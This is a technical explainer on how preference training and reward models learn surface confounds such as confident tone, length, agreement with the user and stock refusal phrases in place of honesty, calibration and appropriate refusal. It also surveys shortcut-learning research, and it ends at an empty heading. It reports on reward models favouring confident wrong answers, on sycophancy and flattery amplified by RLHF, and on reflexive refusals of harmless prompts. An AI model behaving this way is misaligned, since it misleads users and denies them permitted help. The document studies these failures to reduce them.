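# Training honesty, calibration and refusal when surface features vary more than the intended value

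## Preference pairs, margins and confounds

Preference training is a late stage of language model development. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have a person or another model pick the better response in each pair, and adjust the language model to make responses like the preferred ones more likely. The method suits values such as honesty, calibrated uncertainty and appropriate refusal, because people can often pick the more honest of two answers even if they could not write down a rule for honesty. Its weakness is that two responses usually differ in several ways, and the label shows only which one was preferred.

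Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. One response is "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra." The other is "The capital of Australia is Sydney." A hurried rater picks the second, perhaps because it sounds more knowledgeable. The developers wanted to teach calibration, but training on this pair rewards a confident tone and a false statement.

Reward models, the networks that score responses during training, make the same mistake. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on answers with and without a hedge in front. All five tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Putting the hedge before the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

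### From pairs to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for winner and loser). A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. To fit it, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in this form:

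$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives the leader 88%. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

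The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly have the most influence on its training. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding 100 points to the score of every response to one prompt would not change it.

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second step trains the language model (the "policy", $\pi_\theta$) to earn high reward without drifting far from a frozen starting copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A constant $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the best policy under the drift penalty is

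$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's. What remains of each reward, with the policy in training in place of the best one, is the implicit reward:

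$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

It measures how much more likely training has made a response, on a logarithmic scale. The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with $\hat r$ in place of $r$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

### Explicit and implicit margins

The margin of a pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The scores for an explicit margin come from a separate reward model or judge, while those for an implicit margin come from the implicit reward of a policy that has already had some preference training. If that training doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit margin is $0.1 \times \log 4$, or about 0.14.

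The implicit and explicit margins of the same pair can differ widely. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports only a weak correlation between the two in UltraFeedback, a widely used public preference dataset. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had explicit margins across the whole range, including some that were strongly negative. By contrast, implicit margins from two models of different sizes agreed closely. A pair's margin therefore depends on the scorer used to measure it.

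The scorers may disagree partly because they compute their scores differently. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while an implicit one adds up the log-probabilities of the response's specific tokens. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. The implicit models relied more on surface wording and usually ranked responses less accurately after the responses were paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, which neither kind had trained on, the implicit models did about as well or better. Stock phrases therefore seem more likely to distort implicit margins than explicit ones, but this is an inference, because Razin and colleagues did not test honesty or refusal separately.

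### A model with two features

A confound is a surface feature that predicts the preference label, or the score that developers use to select data, without being the value they want to teach. In the Canberra pair the value is calibration and the confound is a confident tone. The simplest model with room for both writes the margin as a weighted sum:

$$s = w_v \cdot \Delta v + w_c \cdot \Delta c$$

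$\Delta v$ is the value in the chosen response minus the value in the rejected one, and $\Delta c$ is the same difference for the confound. $w_v$ and $w_c$ are the weights the scorer gives to the value and the confound. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) use the same split between value and confound, with many features of each kind. They show that for a log-linear policy, in which a weighted sum of features sets each response's log-probability up to a constant, DPO amounts to logistic regression on these differences.

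In the Canberra pair, the hedged response (Canberra) scores 1 on the value and 0 on the confound, and the confident response (Sydney) scores 0 on the value and 1 on the confound. The rater chose Sydney, so $\Delta v = -1$ and $\Delta c = +1$. A scorer with $w_v = 1$ and $w_c = 2$ gives a margin of $+1$, or a 73% chance that Sydney wins. The pair is conflicting because the value favours one response and the confound favours the other. In a congruent pair, both favour the same response.

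It is tempting to say that confidence or length "varies more" than honesty, but a count of words and a degree of honesty have no common unit. Multiplying each difference by its weight puts both on the scale of the margin, where one can compare them. The confound-to-value ratio does this with variances:

$$R = \frac{w_c^2 \cdot \text{Var}(\Delta c)}{w_v^2 \cdot \text{Var}(\Delta v)}$$

In an example with four pairs, the value difference is +1 or −1, the confound difference is +3 or −3, and each combination occurs once. The value's weight stays at 1.

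| Pair | $\Delta v$ | $\Delta c$ | Margin, $w_c = 1$ ($R = 9$) | Margin, $w_c = 1/3$ ($R = 1$) | Margin, $w_c = 0$ ($R = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent, both favour the chosen response | +1 | +3 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| Conflicting, value favours the chosen response | +1 | −3 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| Conflicting, confound favours the chosen response | −1 | +3 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Congruent, both favour the rejected response | −1 | −3 | −4 | −2 | −1 |

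With equal weights the ratio is 9, and the confound determines the sign of the margin in all four pairs. With $w_c = 1/3$ the two contributions are equal, and the conflicting pairs have a margin of zero. In the last column the confound still varies three times as widely as the value but contributes nothing to the margin, because wide variation does harm only when the scorer gives the feature some weight.

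In real preference data, two features can vary about equally often but differ greatly in how strongly they predict raters' choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates what a dataset can measure (features that differ between the two responses) from what its raters express (features that predict their choices). In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, 12% of pairs differed in whether the answer depended on the user's circumstances or gave a definite recommendation, but this changed the chance of winning by only 1 percentage point. In LMArena, a public site where users vote between models, 16% of pairs differed in whether a response refused the request, and refusing lowered the chance of winning by 31 points. These figures are associations in the raters' choices, with length held constant. The weight a model learns for a feature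 also depends on how easily the model can extract it.

The weight $w_c$ can even change sign from one scorer to the next. Fein and colleagues took correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model pad them to about 477 words. An older reward model then ranked the correct answer above a wrong one much more often than before the padding. Several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, did so less often than before the padding. Every model scored the same responses, so the difference came from $w_c$.

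If $\Delta v$ and $\Delta c$ rise and fall together, the ratio leaves out the part of the margin's variance that they share. It also misses constant differences. If the chosen response is longer by the same amount in every pair, $\Delta c$ has no variance and the ratio is zero. This constant difference cannot change how a scorer ranks the pairs, but it can still teach a model to write longer responses, since Moya and colleagues show that an average difference is generally enough for DPO to put weight on a confound. The ratio can therefore help in reasoning about selection by margin, but a low value does not show that a dataset is suitable for training.

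Real pairs also contain more than one confound, and these tend to be correlated. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a scorer that favours short responses would also, to some degree, favour flattery.

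### Pure confounds, partly informative ones and noise

Some confounds have nothing to do with quality. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models were sensitive to an answer's position in a list of options. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit in which a leading reward model gave higher scores to text with triple spaces between the words. Features like these should have zero weight, so removing their influence discards no useful information.

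Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer often contains more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits quality into desirability, which includes qualities like trustworthiness and does not depend on length, and information mass, which does. In the two-feature model, some of what looks like $\Delta c$ therefore belongs in $\Delta v$, and a developer who forces the weight on length to zero discards that part. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work in which two methods of suppressing length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had good reason to want the longer response.

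Often the data cannot show how much of the weight is deserved. In the human comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of assessing quality, the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of cases. The researchers regenerated responses to reverse the difference in length and had annotators judge the pairs again, but even this could not isolate length, since rewriting a response to a word count may change its quality too. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the general arithmetic for two normally distributed features with correlation $\rho$. The share of pairs in which they point in opposite directions is

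$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The two features favor different responses in half of all pairs when they are unrelated, in 14% at a correlation of 0.9, and in under 5% at 0.99. A learner has to estimate the two features' weights largely from these conflicting pairs, so when there are few of them, a handful of odd labels can change the estimate a lot.

Random label noise makes a model learn the intended value more weakly, but doesn't push it to learn something else instead. Deng and colleagues model this noise as an error added to the true difference in reward before the rater chooses, and they show that it shrinks the learned weights towards zero. In the extreme case, the labels are coin flips and the best weight on every feature is zero.

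Suppose two datasets each have the wrong label on 20% of their pairs. In the first, raters slipped at random, so the errors favour confident answers about as often as hesitant ones. In the second, every error favours the more confident response, so only training on this dataset pushes a model towards confidence. Collecting more pairs helps with the first dataset because random errors average out, but it does not help with the second if the new pairs come from the same raters. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for log-linear policies close to their reference model, showing that more data from the same source does not change the weight on the confound.

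### Three values and their usual confounds

Honesty means asserting only what one has good reason to believe. Its usual confound is agreement with the user, one of 24 response features that *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested against 15,000 human comparisons. Calibration means matching expressed confidence to the chance of being right, and its usual confound is confident wording, whether or not the answer is correct. Appropriate refusal means declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Its usual confound is a stock refusal phrase in reply to a prompt that contains alarming words.

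Developers also use margins to decide how to train on the pairs they already have. Filtering drops pairs whose margin falls outside some range, and reweighting keeps every pair but weights some more heavily in the loss. A curriculum changes the order of the pairs during training, commonly starting with the easy ones, which have large margins.

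## Why models learn the easier feature

Experiments in supervised learning, where a model learns to match inputs to known labels, show that training often gives more weight to a weaker predictor of the label than to the best one. A model may rely on the weaker predictor because it is easier to use. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and artificial data, where researchers can change one feature at a time and know the right answer for every example.

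### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. A standard test uses new examples from the same source as the training data. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, so do most cows in the test, and a model that detects grass scores well. The shortcut shows up only on examples that separate cows from grass, such as a cow on a beach.

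In a small demonstration, a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have separated them by shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended answer. The type of network also mattered. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so it could not have used location in this way.

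Language models learn shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a test in which BERT, an early language model, had to pick the correct line of argument. It beat chance by detecting words such as "not", and dropped to chance when researchers removed these cues from the dataset. BERT's pretraining on a large body of text did not prevent the shortcut.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why a model might use a feature. Predictivity is how well the feature predicts the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model extracts and uses the feature, regardless of how well it predicts the label.

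To vary them separately, they built artificial data from two hidden numbers per example, a core feature and a shortcut feature. Each number is normally distributed with variance 1, around $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. The feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label:

$$\rho = \Phi(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A feature with $\mu = 1.28$ is right 90% of the time. The researchers then multiplied each number by an amplification factor and mapped both into a 100-dimensional input. Amplification makes a feature larger in the input without changing how often its sign is right.

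In a model that adds up weighted features, a feature three times as large as another gains weight three times as fast. That weight then multiplies the larger feature, so the feature's contribution to the output grows nine times as fast. Something close to this happens when a surface feature varies more than the intended value.

Some reliance on the shortcut is correct, because two imperfect clues are better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with a Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the best possible use of both features. They measured reliance on a grid of 900 points, as the agreement between a model's decisions and the sign of the shortcut, minus the agreement with the sign of the core feature. The shortcut bias is the difference between the two models:

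$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

It runs from −1 to +1, and zero means that the network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as it should.

The core feature was right 90% of the time throughout. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more available, the networks relied on it too much. Amplifying the shortcut enough made them rely mainly on it even when it was less predictive; one network in the paper had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

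The same thing happened with pictures of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour was one of the two features. An image classifier relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, even if the square's colour was the better predictor.

Hermann and colleagues also derived how the two properties trade off in a very wide ReLU network (a common nonlinear type) with two layers. Such a network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

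$$a_1 \mu_1 > a_2 \mu_2$$

where $a$ is a feature's amplification. By this formula, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time outweighs a core feature that is right 90% of the time once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large. A shortcut that is right only 60% of the time needs about five times the amplification. These thresholds are rough, because the derivation assumes that examples of a class vary little, and it gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

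### The Waterbirds tests

Waterbirds is a dataset of photographed birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the confound. A waterbird on water is a congruent example, and a waterbird on land is a conflicting one, which Hermann and colleagues call incongruent.

They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, the classifiers' accuracy rose on congruent images and fell sharply on conflicting ones. The Bayes-optimal classifier changed far less, since the bird alone gives the answer almost every time. The researchers then made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning it grey. Each change raised accuracy on conflicting images while leaving the background as predictive as before, which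 is good evidence that availability matters in its own right.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) reports accuracy for each combination of bird and background. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training images and half of the test images. The classifier had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Test image | Type | Correct |
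|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | Congruent | 92.7% |
| Waterbird on land | Conflicting | 47.2% |
| Landbird on land | Congruent | 99.4% |
| Landbird on water | Conflicting | 76.0% |

Changing the background lowered accuracy by about 45 percentage points for waterbirds and 23 for landbirds. The classifier probably did better on landbirds because they outnumber waterbirds in the training data. Averaging accuracy over all four groups would hide most of this, and averaging over a test set with the same proportions as the training set would hide even more.

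### Simplicity bias

A feature may be more available because it needs a simpler rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures this by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from one feature alone. If positive examples lie to the right of zero and negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in seven bands, the boundary needs six.

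In one experiment, a network could reach 95% accuracy using only the simple feature, or 100% using any one of the complex seven-band features. Networks trained on all of them reached about 95% on new data. To find out which features the networks used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values across examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50%, while shuffling the complex features made essentially no difference.

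The networks could learn the complex features. When trained on the same number of examples without the simple feature, they reached 100%. The simple feature, though a worse predictor, had kept them from learning the complex ones.

A repeat of the test used images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photograph alone. Averaging several networks did not solve the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it.

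Shah and colleagues also point out that a network using only the simple feature remains highly confident even when every complex feature points to a different answer. A well-calibrated network would be less confident when the evidence conflicts. However, these datasets are deliberately extreme, and real features rarely divide so cleanly into simple and complex ones.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a mechanism by which an easy feature can block a hard one. It follows from the logistic loss, $-\log \sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the model's margin in favour of the correct label. Training changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, and the size of that slope is

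$$\sigma(-s)$$

An example's effect on the weights depends on the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer, so examples that the model already classifies correctly and confidently have little effect on any weight.

Suppose that an easy and a hard feature both point to the correct label.

1. At the start the margin is zero, so every example has a slope of 0.5.
2. The easy feature's contribution to the margin grows faster. When it reaches 2, the slope has fallen to 0.12.
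3. When it reaches 4, the slope is 0.018, about one twenty-eighth of its starting size.
4. The same slope multiplies the update to the hard feature's weight, so the hard feature now learns about 28 times more slowly than at the start, although it has contributed almost nothing.

Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term and gave a bound for a simple case. Every example of a class contains one feature, and a share $\lambda$ of them also contains another. Both features occur only in that class, so either is enough to identify it. If training stops when the network is at least $1-\delta$ confident on every example of the class, its confidence in an example with only the rarer feature is at most

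$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda \log((1-\delta)/\delta)}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a required confidence of 99.99%, the bound is 72%. A network was also trained on photographs in which the dogs had been brightened and the cats darkened. It classified new altered photographs perfectly but got only 43.2% of unaltered ones right, which is worse than guessing, even though the training photographs also showed the animals' shapes.

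A more general definition comes from Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*. If $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ is the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

They prove that when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples, strengthening one reduces how much a simplified network finally learns about the other. Their "strength" combines predictivity with availability, as Hermann and colleagues point out, so the theorem does not show which of the two is responsible.

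Their illustration shows that whether a network learns a second feature can depend on the errors the easy feature leaves. They trained a network on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary and used both coordinates. When they shifted the classes slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate.

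Starvation can help when the easy feature remains reliable after training, because ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting. For cases where it does harm, Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This limits how much the easy feature can increase the margin, so the slope of the loss stays larger and the model continues to learn the hard feature.

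### Why a few conflicting examples matter

When the easy feature points the wrong way on an example, the margin is negative, so the loss has a steep slope. If the easy feature shifts the margin by 4, the slope is about 55 times as steep on an example where it points the wrong way as on one where it points the right way. How much the model eventually learns about the hard feature depends on the number of these conflicting examples.

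LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a network prioritizes the easier feature when almost no training examples contradict it. In their problem, the label depends on whether two inputs are equal or different (the XOR function), so neither input predicts the label alone. A third input, the easier feature, matches the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of examples. They train a two-layer ReLU network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small random batches of data.

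After a very short phase in which the two layers line up, both features grow exponentially, but the spurious one has a large head start and soon determines nearly all predictions. Large margins on the congruent examples then suppress learning of the XOR rule, as in gradient starvation. Accuracy approaches 100% on congruent examples and 0% on conflicting ones, even when there is enough data that the model would learn XOR if the spurious input were absent.

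The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. With a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar find a different outcome, supported by simulations and a simplified analysis. The spurious feature's contribution stops growing when the congruent and conflicting examples balance, at

$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

At that point, the average slope available for learning the hard feature is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$.

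| Conflicting examples | Easy feature stops at | Slope left for the hard feature | Share of starting slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.18 | 36% |
| 5% | 2.9 | 0.095 | 19% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.020 | 4% |

The network therefore keeps learning the hard feature, though slowly, and in the simplified analysis that feature eventually overtakes the easy one. In simulations with enough conflicting examples, the network learned XOR but kept the spurious feature in a separate group of neurons.

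A shortcut that a network learns early can later become less dominant. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that a network trained on coloured digits learned the colour first, but the digit became dominant later. Smaller training batches reduced the final bias, while noise in the images increased it. Their theoretical explanation is weaker support than the observation because it assumes that separate subnetworks for the two features already exist.

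### Speed of learning and final reliance

Lim and colleagues explain the head start with the neural tangent kernel. For any two inputs, this kernel measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output that the network learns independently, each at its own speed. With a squared-error loss and a very wide network, the remaining error in pattern $i$ shrinks as

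$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is training time and $\lambda_i$ here is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the slower pattern still has 63% of its error when the faster one is down to 1%. Lim and colleagues prove for linear networks that a feature shared by a large cluster of examples has a large eigenvalue. In Waterbirds, birds on their usual backgrounds form such clusters.

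Fast learning need not mean lasting reliance, since a slower feature could catch up. Lim and colleagues find that it often does not. For clusters whose centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on the direction of a cluster containing a share $\pi_k$ of the data is, apart from its sign,

$$\frac{\pi_k}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k}$$

where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. With a variance of 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With no variance, both get a weight of 1. This helps explain why Hermann and colleagues could prove that linear networks have no availability bias, since their proof assumes very small variance.

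The result also limits what gradient starvation can explain. When Lim and colleagues trained their Waterbirds classifier with squared error or spectral decoupling, shortcut learning persisted, and overall accuracy stayed at about 82% under every loss. Preventing large margins therefore does not fully prevent shortcut learning.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can add to the problem. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show that, given enough data and labels that depend only on the core feature, linear regression without a penalty does not rely on the spurious feature on average, but adding a penalty introduces that reliance. A feature with three times the range needs only a third of the weight to make the same contribution, and so incurs a ninth of a squared penalty. They also prove that the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary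 test data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still rising with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on such data will therefore get a model that relies partly on the spurious feature.

### From image classifiers to preference training

The loss carries over most directly to preference training, because the Bradley-Terry and DPO losses are also logistic and their slopes shrink in the same way as the margin grows. If a confident tone already gives the chosen response a margin of 4, that pair contributes little gradient for learning honesty. The slope is steepest for pairs where tone and honesty conflict and raters choose the honest response, which is why some methods upweight the examples a model gets wrong. This follows from the form of the loss, but none of these experiments measured it on honesty, calibration or refusal.

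In Waterbirds the label always follows the bird, so every image in which the bird and background conflict teaches the intended feature. Preference labels differ in a major way because human raters may prefer the confident answer, as in the Canberra pair, and such pairs teach the confound. A model that learns tone from these labels may be accurately using a feature that predicts them, and making tone less available would not correct the labels.

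Pretraining can also change which feature is easier for a model to learn. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to tell dogs from cats in photographs where colour predicted the animal 95% of the time. Without pretraining, the classifier depended on colour. After pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, it relied more on the animals themselves. But on the Waterbirds dataset, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet classified only 47.2% of waterbirds over land correctly.

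When preference training starts, a language model already has features for tone, length and stock phrases, and probably some related to whether a statement is true. The theoretical results mostly assume a network that starts from small random weights or changes little during training, so they cannot predict which of these features is easier for a pretrained model to use. The comparison by Razin and colleagues suggests that the easier feature may also differ between implicit and explicit reward models.

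## How preference training gives weight to a confound

Preference training can only learn which differences between responses correlate with being preferred, and a confound can be one of them even if no rater cares about it. For a simple kind of policy, Moya and colleagues calculate how much weight DPO gives to a confound once training has converged.

### From the loss to the weights

The policy is log-linear, with fixed features $\phi(x,y)$ and weights $\theta$:

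$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$$

Training changes the reference model's weights by $\tilde\theta = \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$. The implicit margin of a pair is $\beta\,\tilde\theta \cdot \Delta\phi$, where $\Delta\phi$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. With one value and one confound, the margin is $w_v \Delta v + w_c \Delta c$, where $w = \beta\tilde\theta$.

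The final weights follow in four steps.

1. Each pair pushes the weights in the direction of its $\Delta\phi$. As in gradient starvation, the push shrinks as the margin $s$ grows, in proportion to $1 - \sigma(s)$.
2. At the start every margin is zero, so all pairs push equally hard and the average push is proportional to $\mu$, the average of $\Delta\phi$. If chosen responses contain more of the confound on average, its weight starts to grow at the first step.
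3. While margins are small, $1 - \sigma(s)$ is close to $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{s}{4}$. The gradient of the loss is then approximately $-\frac{\beta}{2}\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\Sigma\tilde\theta$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ holds the average squares and products of the feature differences.
4. The weights stop changing when this gradient is zero:

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

For two features, one can solve this by hand. If $m_v$ and $m_c$ are the average differences, $S_{vv}$ and $S_{cc}$ the average squared differences, and $S_{vc}$ the average product, the confound's weight is

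$$w_c = \frac{2\,(S_{vv}\, m_c - S_{vc}\, m_v)}{S_{vv} S_{cc} - S_{vc}^2}$$

A confound can gain weight in two ways, one for each term in the numerator. The first, which Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias, occurs when chosen responses have more of the confound on average than rejected ones. The second is leakage, which occurs when the confound is correlated with the value. They prove that if either $m_c$ or $S_{vc}$ is nonzero, the confound's weight is also nonzero, unless the two terms cancel exactly.

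### Each route in numbers

Each dataset below has 100 pairs, and every difference is +1 or −1. The chosen response is better on the value in 60 of the 100 pairs, so $m_v = 0.2$.

| | Mean bias only | Correlation only | Raters judge only the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value and confound both favour the chosen response | 35 | 40 | 42 |
| Only the value favours the chosen response | 25 | 20 | 18 |
| Only the confound favours the chosen response | 25 | 10 | 12 |
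| Both favour the rejected response | 15 | 30 | 28 |
| Average confound difference, $m_c$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Average product, $S_{vc}$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Weight on the value, $w_v$ | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Weight on the confound, $w_c$ | 0.40 | −0.19 | 0 |

In the first dataset, the value and the confound are unrelated, but the chosen response has more of the value in 60 pairs and more of the confound in 60 pairs, so the two features get the same weight. A model trained on these pairs would be indifferent between an honest, hesitant answer and a dishonest, confident one.

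In the second, the same response has more of both the value and the confound in 70 pairs, yet raters chose the response with more of the confound only half the time. The confound's weight is negative because raters usually picked the response with more of the value, which usually had more of the confound too. If they had been indifferent to the confound, they would have picked the response with more of it in over half the pairs, so the data imply that they disliked it. Leakage on its own therefore lowers the weight of a confound that is positively correlated with the value.

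These weights come from the small-margin approximation, but with only four kinds of pair the full DPO loss also has an exact solution:

$$w_c = \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{n_{++}\, n_{-+}}{n_{+-}\, n_{--}}$$

The first sign shows whether the value favours the chosen response, and the second shows whether the confound does. The exact weights on the confound are 0.42, −0.20 and 0, close to the approximate weights.

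### When raters judge only the value

In the third dataset, the response with more of the value wins 60% of the time, whether or not it also has more of the confound. Both routes affect the confound's weight, since $m_c$ and $S_{vc}$ are positive, but their effects cancel. The same happens whenever raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and judge only the value, and the policy's features fully capture that value. A confound therefore needs more than correlation with the value to gain lasting weight.

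A confound may keep some weight because training stops too early. The first updates are proportional to the averages, 0.2 for the value and 0.08 for the confound, so the confound's weight initially grows 40% as fast as the value's, and later training has to remove it. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, where the raters judged only the value and the confounds were correlated with it, the weight on the confounds rose during training and then gradually fell.

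A confound can also gain weight because the model represents the value poorly. Suppose that raters still judge only the true value, but the model's feature for it ranks only 80% of pairs correctly, with errors unrelated to the confound. The equation then gives the value feature a weight of about 0.21 and the confound 0.11, because the confound supplies some of the missing information. If the feature ranks only 60% of pairs correctly, the value feature's weight falls to about 0.07 and the confound's rises to 0.15. This may be a common problem with honesty, because a model can detect a confident tone from the wording alone but needs factual information to detect whether an answer is true.

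Moya and colleagues' test with a language model is consistent with this explanation. They trained a small Llama model with DPO on 5,000 comparisons between invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby did not affect the labels, but almost always matched them. The model learned to use these details anyway. It chose correctly in 92% of new pairs of the same kind, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer tracked quality, and 64% when better hotels had worse details.

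### What the theory assumes

The approximation in step 3 is accurate only for small margins. Its error is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. With larger margins, the same average difference produces a larger weight. Moya and colleagues rescaled the predicted weights so that they matched their simulations again.

The theory also assumes fixed features, whereas a language model's features can change during training. To test this limitation, Moya and colleagues mixed the value and the confounds nonlinearly, so that a neural network had to learn to extract both. Its accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on congruent pairs than on conflicting ones. The network therefore still relied on the confounds, although the theory cannot predict the size of the gap.

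The last assumption is that no one's preference would change if the confound changed and the value stayed the same. The equilibrium holds without this assumption, since $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ can come from any raters. The assumption matters because it implies that any weight on the confound is an error about what raters want. When raters do reward the confound, as in the Canberra pair, the error is in the labels instead.

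*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) covers this second case, using pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other is true. If raters favour the agreeing answers by more than the reward model's average error on these pairs, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward. Including prompts from both sides of an issue does not prevent this, because raters can favour agreement with users on each side.

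### More data and a change of setting

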